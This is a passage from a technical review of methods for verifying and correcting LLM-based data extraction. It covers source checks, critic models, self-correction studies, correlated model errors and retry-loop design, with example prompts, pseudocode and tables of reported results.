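Qian's audit suggests that the share is tiny in some tasks. Two inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, read 315 reports on cyberattacks and listed the hacker groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques involved. On the test reports, they found 81% to 98% of the reference answers, depending on the model and the type of item. But only 6% to 34% of what they listed matched the reference. GPT-6.1-Sol, a more expensive model, had the same problem.

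To find out what the surplus contained, Qian sampled 360 of the extracted items, 60 for each model and type. Two language models from other companies labelled each item by whether it appeared in the report, whether it belonged to the attack in question, and whether the extracting model had linked it to the attack correctly. A third model settled major disagreements. Qian then weighted the results to represent the full output.

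Background mentions made up 65.6% of the items. For example, a report on one intrusion might mention a vulnerability that the same group exploited years earlier, and the model would list it as part of the new attack. Another 19.9% did belong to the attack but were missing from the reference list, which includes only the main items, so many of these are arguably not errors. Only 1.2% had no support in the report. These percentages include some items that matched the reference. Without those, background mentions rise to about 75% and unsupported items to 1.4%, so a perfect source check would remove roughly one false positive in seventy.

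The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because language models did the labelling. The search for unsupported items was also deliberately lenient, so 1.2% is a lower bound. Threat reports also contain an unusually large amount of background.

*Demystifying Funding* (Thorne, Shepherd and Maynard, 2026) reports a very different mix of errors in extraction from UK research councils' funding announcements. The best system made 60 errors on 489 questions about award sizes, durations and similar details. In 47 cases it supplied a value where the announcement gave none. Seventeen of those values were correct for a different field, such as the total fund entered as the maximum award. The other 30 looked like fabrications, but four of them occurred elsewhere in the document, so a source check could catch only 26, or 43% of all errors.

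The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Thorne and colleagues asked for specific details that many announcements leave out, which makes a model more likely to invent them, as with the pending HER2 result. Qian's models had to choose among dozens of real names, so they were unlikely to make one up.

### Errors that need a reader

A value entered in the wrong field can pass even when the model must quote the source. In Wu and colleagues' test records, 65 g (65 times the acceleration of gravity) is the limit above which engineers reduce the shaking. The records mention emergency stops but give no threshold for them, and Qwen-plus entered 65 g as that threshold. Its quotation was real and contained "65 g", so the value passed the general check. Only a rule for that field, which required the quotation to mention aborting, removed the value. The researchers had finalised these field-specific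 rules after inspecting the models' errors. A schema with hundreds of fields could need hundreds of such rules.

Such rules are easier to write when documents use fixed labels. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) proposes looking for an amount near words like "Total:" and giving it a lower score if it appears elsewhere. Tables are easier still, because each cell has a known row and column. Wu and colleagues had models summarise a table of results and then swapped numbers within each summary 30 times. Checking only that each number occurred somewhere in the table missed the swaps, but comparing each number with its own cell caught all 30. The rules are harder to write for ordinary prose, which has no cells. A pathologist, for example, can describe a tumour's size in many ways.

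Pairing errors are similar. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025), which covers extracting band gaps (an electrical property of materials), lists an error type in which the software swaps the values of two materials. Every name and number in such a record appears in the source paper.

A model may extract a value even when the text marks it as irrelevant. Qian added a sentence about an invented vulnerability to 45 reports and marked it as unrelated to the case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still linked the vulnerability to the attack in 26.7% of the reports. A source check would accept this error because the string appears in the report.

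Checking values against the source text also misses omissions, because there is no value to look up. When Wu and colleagues deleted one of the three test directions from a record, the quotation check still passed because the remaining quotations were all genuine. A second model's extraction revealed the omission.

Catching these errors requires understanding what the passage says about the field, and a language model can do this only partly. Jacobson and colleagues asked their extraction model, in a separate pass, whether each stored passage supported its value. The model flagged 32 of 69 wrong values, along with 30 of 224 correct ones. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers deliberately swapped two columns and some rows in a table of extracted data, and the reviewing model noticed neither change.

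## Using a language model as the critic

A critic model, which compares a record with its source, can detect a misplaced value that a text search would accept. It can also misread the source, which may lead it to reject a correct value or approve a wrong one.

### A critic for the HER2 field

Suppose the extractor has returned "negative" for HER2, although the pathology report lists the result as pending. A prompt that asks a critic to check this one value might read:

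```text
Check one value in a database record against a pathology report.

Field: her2_status
Meaning: the laboratory's HER2 result for this tumour
Extracted value: negative

Report: Invasive carcinoma of the breast, 2.3 cm in greatest dimension.
Nearest resection margin 4 mm. Oestrogen receptor: positive. HER2: pending.

First copy the words in the report that concern this field, or write null.
Then choose the first verdict that applies:
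  SUPPORTED     the report gives this value for this field
  MISPLACED     the report gives this value, but for something else
  CONTRADICTED  the report gives a different value for this field
  NOT_STATED    the report gives no value for this field

Return JSON with "quote", "verdict" and "reason". Do not suggest a new value.
```

A competent critic would return something like this:

```json
{"quote": "HER2: pending", "verdict": "NOT_STATED",
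 "reason": "The laboratory has not yet reported a HER2 result."}
```

The critic must give the quotation before the verdict because a model generates text in order, so it can base the verdict on the words it has just copied. A program can then confirm that the quotation is in the report. The prompt also includes a definition of the field, without which a critic might accept the oestrogen-receptor result as a HER2 result. The critic must not suggest a new value, because nothing would check its guess once it was in the record.

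Separate labels are useful because the system may be able to use the report to correct a MISPLACED value, but it can only withhold a value that is NOT_STATED.

### Choices in the design

A critic can judge each value separately or the record as a whole. Assi, Karabadji and colleagues (2026) checked every extracted item separately in *Reasoning vs. Critic-Based Verification for Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*. This shows which item is at fault, but the critic has to reread the document for each one. For the 369-field SEC schema, that would mean up to 369 readings of a long company report. *VERDI* (2026) describes a compromise: in a single call, the critic lists the claims, checks them one by one and combines the results. A program then compares the critic's quotations with the source and treats a verdict as unreliable if the quotations match poorly.

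A single verdict on the whole record takes less computation but can hide errors. *LLM-as-Judge for Hallucination Detection*, a blog post about a system that analyses company filings, describes a critic that counts supported and unsupported claims and triggers a retry if more than 30% are unsupported, so an analysis with three false claims out of ten can pass. In one test, the smaller of two critic models counted seven supported and five unsupported claims, or 42% unsupported, but still approved the analysis, a mistake that could have been avoided by applying the threshold in ordinary code.

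Like a source check, a critic that receives only the extracted values misses omissions, so the program must also ask it about empty fields.

Critics' verdicts vary in detail. Assi and colleagues used four labels (correct, negated, speculative and incorrect), which direct the critic's attention to phrases such as "does not" and "might". *CaVe-VLM-CoT* (Rao, Raza and Ramachandram, 2026) answers questions about images and text. Its critic graded the problem as absent, minor or major and stated its confidence. For each faulty claim, it also named the type of error and reported what the evidence showed. This extra detail is useful only if another model will use it to try again.

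The two systems also differ in what they show the critic. Assi and colleagues supplied only the source text and the extracted item, while Rao and colleagues included the full reasoning behind the answer. A critic that sees the reasoning can check each step and its citation, but it may also repeat the extractor's mistake, particularly if the argument for a wrong value is fluent.

The critic may be the same model as the extractor, a different general-purpose model, or a small model trained only to verify. In *PromptPort*, Kotte (2026) trained a verifier for six fields of camera data, such as the lens and shutter speed, taken from short descriptions of photographs. Six language models extracted the fields, and the verifier estimated the probability that each value was correct. The program started with the best model's record, replaced a value if another model's looked clearly more reliable,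 and returned null if none seemed reliable enough.

Kotte tested a verifier that read each description and chose among the values extracted by several models. On 37,346 test descriptions, it raised F1 to 89.0, from 74.5 for the best single model after formatting repairs. Always choosing the best available value would have given 89.6. A verifier that saw the extracted values without the description reached only 69.5, so the verifier needed the source text to be useful. It also had several models' answers to choose from, whereas a critic attached to one extractor can only approve or reject what that extractor returned.

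### The BioRED study

Assi and colleagues measured the effect of letting a critic delete items without asking the extractor to try again. They used 75 abstracts from BioRED, a collection of biomedical abstracts in which experts have marked the relationships between genes, diseases, chemicals and other entities. The extractor received an abstract and a list of its entities, and returned relations such as "gene A, association, disease B". In a second prompt, the critic received the abstract and one relation, and had to judge whether the text explicitly supported that relation. The program kept only the relations that the critic marked as correct.

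The main test used Llama-3.2, a small open model, first with instructions alone (zero-shot) and then with one worked example in the prompt. A false positive here is an extracted relation that doesn't match the experts' list. The paper doesn't give the number of correct relations, but it can be calculated as F × P / (1 − P), where F is the number of false positives and P is the precision. Before the zero-shot critic ran, there were about 57 correct relations (1,089 × 0.050 / 0.950).

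| Llama-3.2 | False positives | Correct relations (derived) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1,089 | 57 | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| Zero-shot, after the critic | 452 | 39 | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| One example | 395 | 59 | 13.0% | 9.4% |
| One example, after the critic | 234 | 52 | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The zero-shot critic removed 58.5% of the false positives, but also about a third of the correct relations, consistent with the fall in recall from 0.090 to 0.062. F1 rose only slightly, from 6.4 to 7.0. Adding one example to the extraction prompt worked better than adding the critic, removing 64% of the false positives with no overall loss of correct relations. When the critic was used with the example, it removed 41% of the remaining false positives and about 12% of the correct relations.

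The same calculation for the other models shows how much the critic's strictness varied. All of these runs included the worked example. "Thinking" means the model reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | False positives removed | Correct relations lost (derived) | Precision before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92.6% | 57% | 33.1% to 74.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, thinking | 64.5% | 43% | 55.7% to 66.7% |
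| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 45.6% | 33% | 43.3% to 48.6% |
| Llama-3.2 | 40.8% | 12% | 13.0% to 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.9% | 5% | 38.3% to 39.9% |

The paper's tables give different precision figures for Llama. One shows a rise from 13.0% to 18.2% and another a rise from 18.2% to 30.7%, both with the same 40.8% fall in false positives. The second rise can't be right, because it would require the number of correct relations to grow by 18%, and this critic can only delete relations.

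Adding a critic cut Claude 4.5 Sonnet's false positives from 95 to 7, but its correct relations also fell from about 47 to 20, so recall dropped from 7.4% to around 3%. Letting the same model think during extraction, without a critic, gave 31 false positives and about 39 correct relations. For a database that needs reasonable coverage, thinking during extraction is probably the better use of the extra computation.

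Assi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 3 Pro gained little because very capable models may already produce near-optimal output on the first pass. A precision of 38.3% seems too low for that. The question the critic was asked is a more likely cause. The researchers found that many errors came from labels, such as "results in" where BioRED requires "positive correlation". A critic that checks only whether the text supports a relation can reasonably approve "results in", but the scoring program will still count it as wrong. To catch such errors, a critic needs the schema's definitions.

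The critic correctly rejected a claim that metformin treats certain patients, because the text said the drug was not recommended for them. It also removed relations that the text described only as possible. But it sometimes failed to track the subject in sentences such as "The drug, an inhibitor of Protein X, showed...", and rejected relations that the text supported.

### The dispute over self-correction

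Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether a model can improve its own answers. In Self-Refine (2023), a model answers, criticises its answer and revises it, often several times. CRITIC (2023) adds outside tools such as a search engine, so the model can base its criticism on new evidence. Later that year, Huang and colleagues reported that models without outside feedback did not reliably improve their answers to reasoning problems, and that revision could make the answers worse.

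Part of the dispute was about how to run a fair test. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that some of the reported gains depended on the answer key. If a program uses the key to stop revising as soon as an answer is right, the model can't change a correct answer to a wrong one, but a working extraction system has no key to use this way.

Newer studies have found clear gains on some tasks and losses on others. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports improvements with and without outside sources, but the improvements were steadier with them. Stav and colleagues tested five models without outside feedback and found the largest gains on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a whole formula comes out true. A solution can be very hard to find, but checking one only requires going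 through the formula.

On SAT, revision turned 17.9% of all Claude Haiku 4.5's answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, raising accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, it corrected 12.75% of the model's answers but turned 13.25% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell slightly. Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate a set of reasoning tasks by how easy their answers were to verify, and the tasks rated easier to verify tended to gain more from revision. They didn't compare revision with attempting the problem again, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation.

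Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports less encouraging results on reading comprehension. The study tested 28 open models on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the models. Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 of its 349 wrong answers (35%) but made 159 of its 2,921 correct answers wrong (5.4%). Its accuracy fell because it had started with far more correct answers than wrong ones. An accurate extractor faces the same problem, because most of the values it could change are already right.

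The wording of the request also affected accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same initial answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. The least harmful instruction was to double-check the answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. When pressed harder to change their answers, the models spoiled more additional answers than they corrected.

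### Whether rereading the source helps

Extraction should arguably suit self-correction better than mathematics or general knowledge does, because the critic can reread the document and has to find evidence for only one value instead of filling a whole record. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that verification helped most with logic and mathematics. It helped less with factual knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

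Extractions vary in how hard they are to check. Checking that a margin is 4 mm requires finding one sentence. Deciding whether a software vulnerability belongs to the current attack or to the background takes the same judgement as extracting it. Confirming that a document does not mention something is also hard, because the critic has to read the whole document.

The results suggest that access to the source gives a critic useful but limited information. In the BoolQ test, most models did worse after revising, even though they had the passage. The BioRED critics had the abstracts but deleted between 5% and 57% of the correct relations. When Jacobson and colleagues' model rechecked its own extractions, it missed more than half of the wrong values.

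In both extraction studies, the critics flagged wrong items more often than correct ones, so their verdicts were somewhat informative, but no critic was accurate enough to justify deleting every value it rejected. The BoolQ losses arose differently, because the model replaced its answer instead of only marking it as doubtful. A system that keeps the original value alongside the critic's verdict can still send the case to a person or look for stronger evidence before changing anything.

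### Errors that the extractor and critic share

A critic is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the extractor, but language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. In a second dataset covering 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance.

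Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies. A better critic from another provider may therefore be less independent than expected. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

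*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from extraction itself that different models tend to get the same fields wrong. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each filled in 48 fields for each of eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients. Not counting partly correct answers, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 of the 384 fields and Gemini on 21. Both were wrong on 15 fields, compared with about 1.4 expected if their errors were independent (25 × 21 / 384).

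Some of this overlap must come from fields that are hard for any reader, and some may come from mistakes in the human reference. Two wrong answers can also differ, and comparing them would then reveal a problem. Still, Gemini's answer was fully correct in only 9 of the 25 fields that GPT-5.2 got wrong. Neither model reviewed the other's answers, so the study doesn't measure how a critic would perform, but it suggests that a critic from another company would misread many of the same passages.

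Critics share some of their mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. Under the usual formula for correlated measurements, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes judges share. For extraction, this would mean checking a sample of the values every critic approved, as well as the ones they disputed.

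Lu and colleagues found the same problem when they varied the relationship between the model that solved a problem and the model that verified the answer. They measured the benefit of verification as the accuracy of the approved answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. This benefit was smallest when a model verified its own work and largest when the verifier came from a different family of models. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often the verifier accepted wrong answers.

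One reason may be that newer models already check their work while answering, which leaves fewer errors for an additional check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. These tests favour a critic from a different model family, though they used reasoning and knowledge problems, so the size of the effect could differ for extraction.

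### A preference for its own output

A critic might also approve an answer too readily because it wrote the answer itself. This bias differs from a shared misreading, which would lead the critic to accept the same mistake from any model. Hiding which model wrote an answer, or rewording it, might reduce a bias towards a familiar style but wouldn't correct a misunderstanding of the document.

*HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models could recognise fake academic citations. GPT-5.1 caught 65.6% of 90 fakes it had generated itself, while Qwen3-235B caught 73.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2 72.2%. The gap is only six or seven citations, and GPT-5.1 may flag fewer citations in general. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation* (2026) had models grade answers to health questions against lists of criteria, a task closer to a field-by-field check. One small Gemma model overrated its own answers by nearly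 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference for theirs. The bias was lower for criteria that were easier to verify, such as whether an answer followed its instructions.

Much of the earlier evidence for self-preference may reflect something else. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model had given a worse answer than a competitor but might still vote for its own. They replaced the model's answer with an equally poor one from another model and asked the first model to judge again. If it chose the substitute just as often, authorship couldn't be the reason.

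This comparison accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The models were mostly unsure about questions they had got wrong. But on a set of general instructions, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers about 23 percentage points more than it did those of other models.

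When a critic checks single values against a quotation, misreadings it shares with the extractor are probably a bigger problem than self-preference. Using a different model as the critic may reduce both, but a developer can only find out by testing the two models together on labelled documents.

### The size of the critic

Rao and colleagues give the clearest example of a loop that depended on the size of its critic. In their system, one model writes search queries, another answers a multiple-choice question using the results, and a verifier checks the citations. If the verifier finds a serious problem, it sends feedback to the first model, which searches again. The system makes at most three attempts.

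The tests ran verifiers with about 8 billion and 32 billion parameters on 1,000 school science questions. The accuracy gain is relative to a version with no verifier, which got 70.4% of the answers right.

| Measure | 8B verifier | 32B verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions to accept or reject | 9.9% | 52.5% |
| Feedback quality | 0% | 27.4% |
| Gain in answer accuracy | 4.3 points | 16.7 points |

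Random guessing would get about half the decisions right, so the small verifier must have been heavily biased towards the wrong verdict, perhaps by approving almost everything. But the standard for a correct decision is imperfect. Rao and colleagues counted a response as acceptable only if the answer was right and its citations passed two automatic tests, so a verifier's decision to approve a right answer was marked wrong if the citations failed either test.

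A gain of 16.7 points is also surprising given that the verifier's decisions were near chance. Part of the gain may come from the new search results that each retry brings in. The verifier also gives its own answer, which Rao and colleagues note sometimes overrode a correct one, so some of the gain may come from having a larger model answer the question. The full system also includes a step that adds missing citations. A critic for extraction has only the original document to work with, so its gains could be smaller.

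The blog post on company filings gives similar evidence on a much smaller scale. The author compared Llama critics with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters on nine invented analyses. The larger critic rejected all three analyses in which the author had changed some figures by 5–15%, while the smaller one accepted all three. Each critic also rejected one of the three analyses without planted errors, the larger one because it treated paraphrases of the source as unsupported claims. Nine cases are too few to establish error rates, but altering figures in this way is a useful test for anyone choosing a critic for financial or medical data.

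Larger verifiers aren't better in every respect. Lu and colleagues found that they were more accurate overall, but often accepted more wrong answers from models in their own family. On reasoning and mathematics problems, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found no consistent improvement in self-verification with scale. Training can also make up for small size. Kotte's verifier has only 66 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the smaller verifier in Rao and colleagues' test, but it learned from 248,964 labelled examples of the same six fields, more than most extraction projects have.

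## What the retry message says and how the loop runs

When a check rejects a record, the program must determine what to send back to the model and how much of the record to redo. A poor choice can leave the error in place or replace correct values with wrong ones.

### The loop in pseudocode

Most feedback loops follow this pattern:

```text
record  = extract(document, schema)
errors  = check(record, document)
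retries = 0

while errors and retries < limit:
    message = describe(errors)
    record  = extract(document, schema, history, message)
    errors  = check(record, document)
    retries = retries + 1

if errors:
    give_up(record, errors)
else:
    store(record)
```

The `check` step can combine a validator, source checks and a critic. The loop in *PARSE* (2025), for example, looks for missing required fields, then for values that don't appear in the source text, and then for broken schema rules. It returns the details of whatever failed. The designer still has to make several choices:

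| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| What `describe` returns | The raw error, or an explanation of what the field needs |
| What `history` contains | Nothing, the last attempt, or every attempt so far |
| What the model redoes | The whole record, or only the fields that failed |
| The value of `limit` | Often two or three |
| What `give_up` does | Raise an error, drop the record, empty the failed fields, or ask a person |

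The Python library Instructor runs this loop for records defined in Pydantic. The sample message in its *Retry Mechanisms* guide lists each error on its own line, such as "price: ensure this value is greater than 0", and ends with a request to fix the errors. If a language model checks the output, Instructor can return that model's explanation as the error.

A retry message can include only the errors that the check reports. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) found that formatting errors often hid a second violation. A message can also state a rule for the first time. One of Verma's rules for identifiers was not in the prompt, so the model could receive it only in a retry message, after an output had broken it.

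Keeping earlier attempts in the prompt shows the model what has already failed. It also makes each call longer and leaves the wrong values in the text the model uses to generate its next answer.

The limit needs a clear definition, because "three attempts" and "three retries" differ by one call. Instructor counts retries, so a limit of two allows three calls, and its default of zero switches the loop off. When the retries run out, the library raises an error that contains every failed attempt, why each one failed and the total tokens used. An engineer can then see whether the model kept making the same mistake or made a new one each time.

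An example in Instructor's guide shows why some errors should not go back to the model. The source text reads "Product: Pen, Price: -5", and the schema requires a price above zero. The guide presents the negative price as an error for the model to correct, but the extracted price matches the text, so the model can pass the check only by returning a price that the text doesn't contain.

### Loops in three scientific databases

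The simplest retry repeats the original prompt. *Reading Between the Citations* (Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran, 2026) used this method when building a database of how 127 papers on 3D point clouds (sets of points that represent objects or scenes) discuss each other. For each pair of papers, Qwen3-Max extracted claims and labelled them as criticism, adoption, comparison or neutral mention. If the output didn't fit the Pydantic schema, the program waited two seconds and sent the same prompt again, making at most three attempts in total.

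The model ran at temperature 0, choosing the most probable token at each step, so repeating a request would normally produce the same output. Ding and colleagues therefore describe the retries as protection against network failures rather than a way to get a different answer. After three failures, the program logged the pair of papers and dropped it. A persistent schema error could leave the database without any claims about that pair, but it couldn't add an unchecked one.

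The finished database has 8,260 claims. One researcher labelled 150 passages by hand, and the model assigned exactly the same set of labels to 85.3% of them. The loop probably had little effect on this figure, because it retried only output that broke the schema and gave the model no new information.

Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026), in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, describe a system that extracts data about perovskite solar cells, which use a particular family of crystals to absorb light. If the output doesn't fit the Pydantic model, the Instructor library retries up to three times and adds the history of errors to the request.

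The system doesn't retry when a value fails a later check. If it can't find an extracted number in the article, even after allowing for rounding and different units, it removes the number. It also calculates each cell's efficiency from the current density, voltage and fill factor (a measure of how much of the theoretical power the cell delivers). If the result differs from the reported efficiency by more than 0.2 percentage points, the system discards the entry.

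Discarding the entry reduces yield but avoids the risk that the model will change a correct value on retry. Suppose a model extracts a current density of 24 mA/cm², a voltage of 1.10 V, a fill factor of 80% and an efficiency of 20.1%. The first three values imply an efficiency of 21.1%. A retry message about the mismatch wouldn't show which number was wrong, and the model could satisfy the equation by changing any of the four.

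Shabih and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4, which had a precision above 90% in every broad category of field on 20 test papers describing 101 solar cells. They measured precision before the filters removed any values, and the figures don't separate first attempts from retries.

A third design sends back only the faulty field. In *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers*, Fang, Lü and colleagues (2026) extracted the designs of infrared lasers built from long sequences of very thin layers. Ordinary code removes formatting marks and checks the brackets. It then checks that each number is within the schema's range and that the lists of materials, widths and doping levels have equal lengths. If a field fails, the program resubmits it with the expected units, range or consistency rule.

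Such a message suits the errors that Fang and colleagues describe. In one case, the model extracted layer widths of 3.8 and 13.0 as 0.38 and 1.3, probably because it confused nanometres with ångströms, which are ten times smaller. Naming the unit can prompt the model to reread the numbers without suggesting what they should be.

Across 12 models and 42 papers, average F1 was 70.4% with this pipeline and 64.7% with a conventional prompt. The pipeline also gave the models a much more detailed schema, so the loop may have contributed only part of the gain. Results for individual models ranged from a gain of 24.1 points for GLM-4.6 to a loss of 9.8 points for GPT-5.

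### Ray and Goyal's comparison of retry messages

These database results describe whole systems and can't show which retry message works best. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested the message itself, using text adventure games instead of documents. They generated 50 small games, each with three rooms, four objects and a two-step quest. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the software ran it from the start of the game. If the plan failed, the model received feedback and tried again, for up to four calls per game.

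In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. Ray and Goyal compared four kinds of feedback for such failures:

- **Raw error:** "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state", with the numbering starting at zero.
- **Location and rejected value:** a JSON record with a failure label, the position of the failed command and its text, "open chest".
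- **Alternatives in prose:** the location, the rejected value and up to 12 commands that the game would accept at that point.
- **Alternatives in JSON:** the same information in named fields, plus the failure label.

After receiving the JSON version with alternatives, the model replaced "open chest" with a command to examine the chest, and the new plan won the game.

The table gives the number of games won out of 50. The two models were compressed versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, both small open models from 2024.

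| Feedback | Qwen, first call | Qwen, within four calls | Llama, first call | Llama, within four calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 8 | 14 (28%) | 6 | 8 (16%) |
| Location and rejected value | 11 | 18 (36%) | 8 | 9 (18%) |
| Alternatives in prose | 9 | 35 (70%) | 6 | 29 (58%) |
| Alternatives in JSON | 9 | 36 (72%) | 7 | 29 (58%) |

The first call came before any feedback, so subtracting first-call wins from the total shows what the retries added. With the raw error in the retry message, Qwen won six more games through retries and Llama won two more. Adding the location and rejected value changed those gains to seven and one, practically no improvement. With alternatives in JSON, the gains were 27 games for Qwen and 22 for Llama.

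Writing the retry message in JSON instead of prose made almost no difference to the number of wins. JSON needed somewhat fewer calls: 130 instead of 147 for Qwen, and 149 instead of 161 for Llama. The JSON message also included the failure label, so the format may not be the only reason for the drop in calls.

Extra calls didn't make up for an uninformative message. On a subset of 15 games, Ray and Goyal raised the limit from four calls to eight. With the raw error, Qwen still won four games and Llama still won two. With alternatives in JSON, Qwen went from 11 wins to 12 and Llama from nine to 11. The subset is small, but alternatives also led to more wins than the raw error when Qwen's output included some randomness. In each of three 20-game runs, Qwen won five or six games with the raw error and 13 to 16 with alternatives.

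Ray and Goyal also ran Qwen on 15 programming tasks, where the loop used one test and the rest were hidden. Qwen's first answer passed the visible test every time, so the loop never sent feedback, even for the one answer that failed the hidden tests.

### Listing valid values for an extraction model

Ray and Goyal's experiment didn't involve extraction, and applying its main lesson to extraction could do harm. The list of valid commands gave the model true information about the state of the game, but a schema's list of permitted values contains no information about the document.

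Suppose an extractor correctly returns "pending" for HER2. The validator's standard error quotes that value and lists the three permitted results. Once the program adds the field name, the message has all the information that the most successful messages in the games contained. But the source report supports none of the permitted results, so the message could lead the model to guess. An error saying that a list has too few entries carries a similar risk.

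The game results contain a hint of this problem. When Ray and Goyal added alternatives in prose to the raw error, the number of Qwen's games that ended with an invalid command fell from 35 to 2. Its wins rose by only 21, so 12 more games ended with plans that ran but didn't win. For Llama, invalid endings fell by 37 and wins rose by 21, which left 16 more such games. The game counted those plans as failures, but a schema check would accept the equivalent in extraction, a record with a permitted but wrong value.

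Alternatives are safer if one of them is always true. If the schema allows "not reported", the error message for "pending" will include the right answer. The program can also describe the form of the answer without listing possible answers:

```text
tumour_size_mm: the value "2.3 cm" is text.
Return the size in the report as a number in millimetres.

her2_status: the value "pending" is not permitted.
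Copy the words in the report that concern HER2.
If they do not give a result, return "not reported".

Leave all other fields unchanged.
```

The first instruction adds the unit, which the validator's message about types would leave out. The second tells the model to reread the report before it chooses a label. The last is there because models can change parts of their output that nobody has questioned.

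### How a retry can damage correct output

*AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) provides a clear example of such damage, although its system translates old business programs, in languages such as COBOL, into Python rather than extracting records. One language model extracts the business rules, a second organises them into a specification, and a third writes the new code. A fourth model tests the code and returns any failures to the third, for up to three rounds.

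Ahmed and Galib tested the system on eight invented programs, with and without this feedback. The table shows the percentage of separate evaluation tests that the final code passed, averaged over three trials with GPT-4o-mini.

| Program | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Order validation | 58.3 | 50.0 |
| Billing disputes | 75.8 | 12.1 |
| Service activation | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Circuit inventory | 0.0 | 25.0 |
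| Fault escalation | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| Contract renewal | 0.0 | 53.3 |
| Account migration | 0.0 | 43.6 |
| Bank transactions | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Average | 23.9 | 23.0 |

The averages are almost identical because large gains and losses cancel out. Feedback helped three programs, in which the errors were local, such as a wrong constant or a missing branch. On billing disputes, the corrections broke rules that had been working, and the number of failed tests rose from about three of 11 to about ten.

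Some of the other differences are less reliable. The fault-escalation score without feedback varied enormously between trials, so the drop there could be chance. Some of the study's zero scores came from code that didn't run, and a single such error can hide many correct rules. The drop on billing disputes, however, is too large for variation between trials to explain.

Records should be somewhat less fragile than programs, because changing a tumour size doesn't normally affect a receptor result. But if the model rewrites the whole record, it could introduce an error in any field. It could correct "2.3 cm" to 23 and wrongly change the margin from 4 to 40 in the same reply. A validator would accept the new margin, and the retry would count as a success in the pass rate.

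### Freezing the fields that passed

One remedy is to freeze every field that passed its checks. The program can request only the failed fields, or request a complete record and restore the earlier values of the fields that passed. Both are more reliable than instructing the model to leave those fields alone, because they don't depend on the model following the instruction.

*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) builds xmemory, a system that stores facts for AI assistants, around this idea. The system first identifies an object in the text, then decides which fields apply to it, and then extracts their values. It treats confirmed facts as fixed in later prompts, and if a check fails, it retries only that step. If it still can't find a value, it can record the value as unknown.

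The paper supports field-level retries with a calculation. Suppose a record has 20 fields and the model gets each one right 97% of the time. The chance that the whole record is right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. If each wrong field gets a second attempt that is also right 97% of the time, the chance of getting a given field right within two attempts is 1 − 0.03², or 99.91%. The chance that the whole record is right then rises to 0.9991²⁰, or about 98%.

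This result generously assumes that the check detects every wrong value and that a second attempt is independent of the first. If the check detects only half of the wrong values, the accuracy of each field after one retry is 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 98.5%, and only about 73% of records are fully correct. If it detects none, that share stays at 54%. The attempts may not be independent either, because a model that misreads a sentence once may well misread it again.

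Real results were much lower than 98%. On a set of insurance claims, xmemory extracted 50.0% of the claims with no errors, and 62.7% when a language model was added to the loop as a judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 61.7% in a single pass. The judge seems to have helped, but the comparison with Gemini doesn't isolate the effect of retries, because xmemory also divides the extraction into stages.

Freezing can also preserve a mistake, since a value can pass its checks and still be wrong. Suppose the extractor swaps the two lengths in the pathology report, returning "4 mm" as the tumour size and 23 as the margin. The validator rejects only the tumour size, because it is text. If the program freezes the margin and the model then returns the correct tumour size, the record will contain 23 in both fields.

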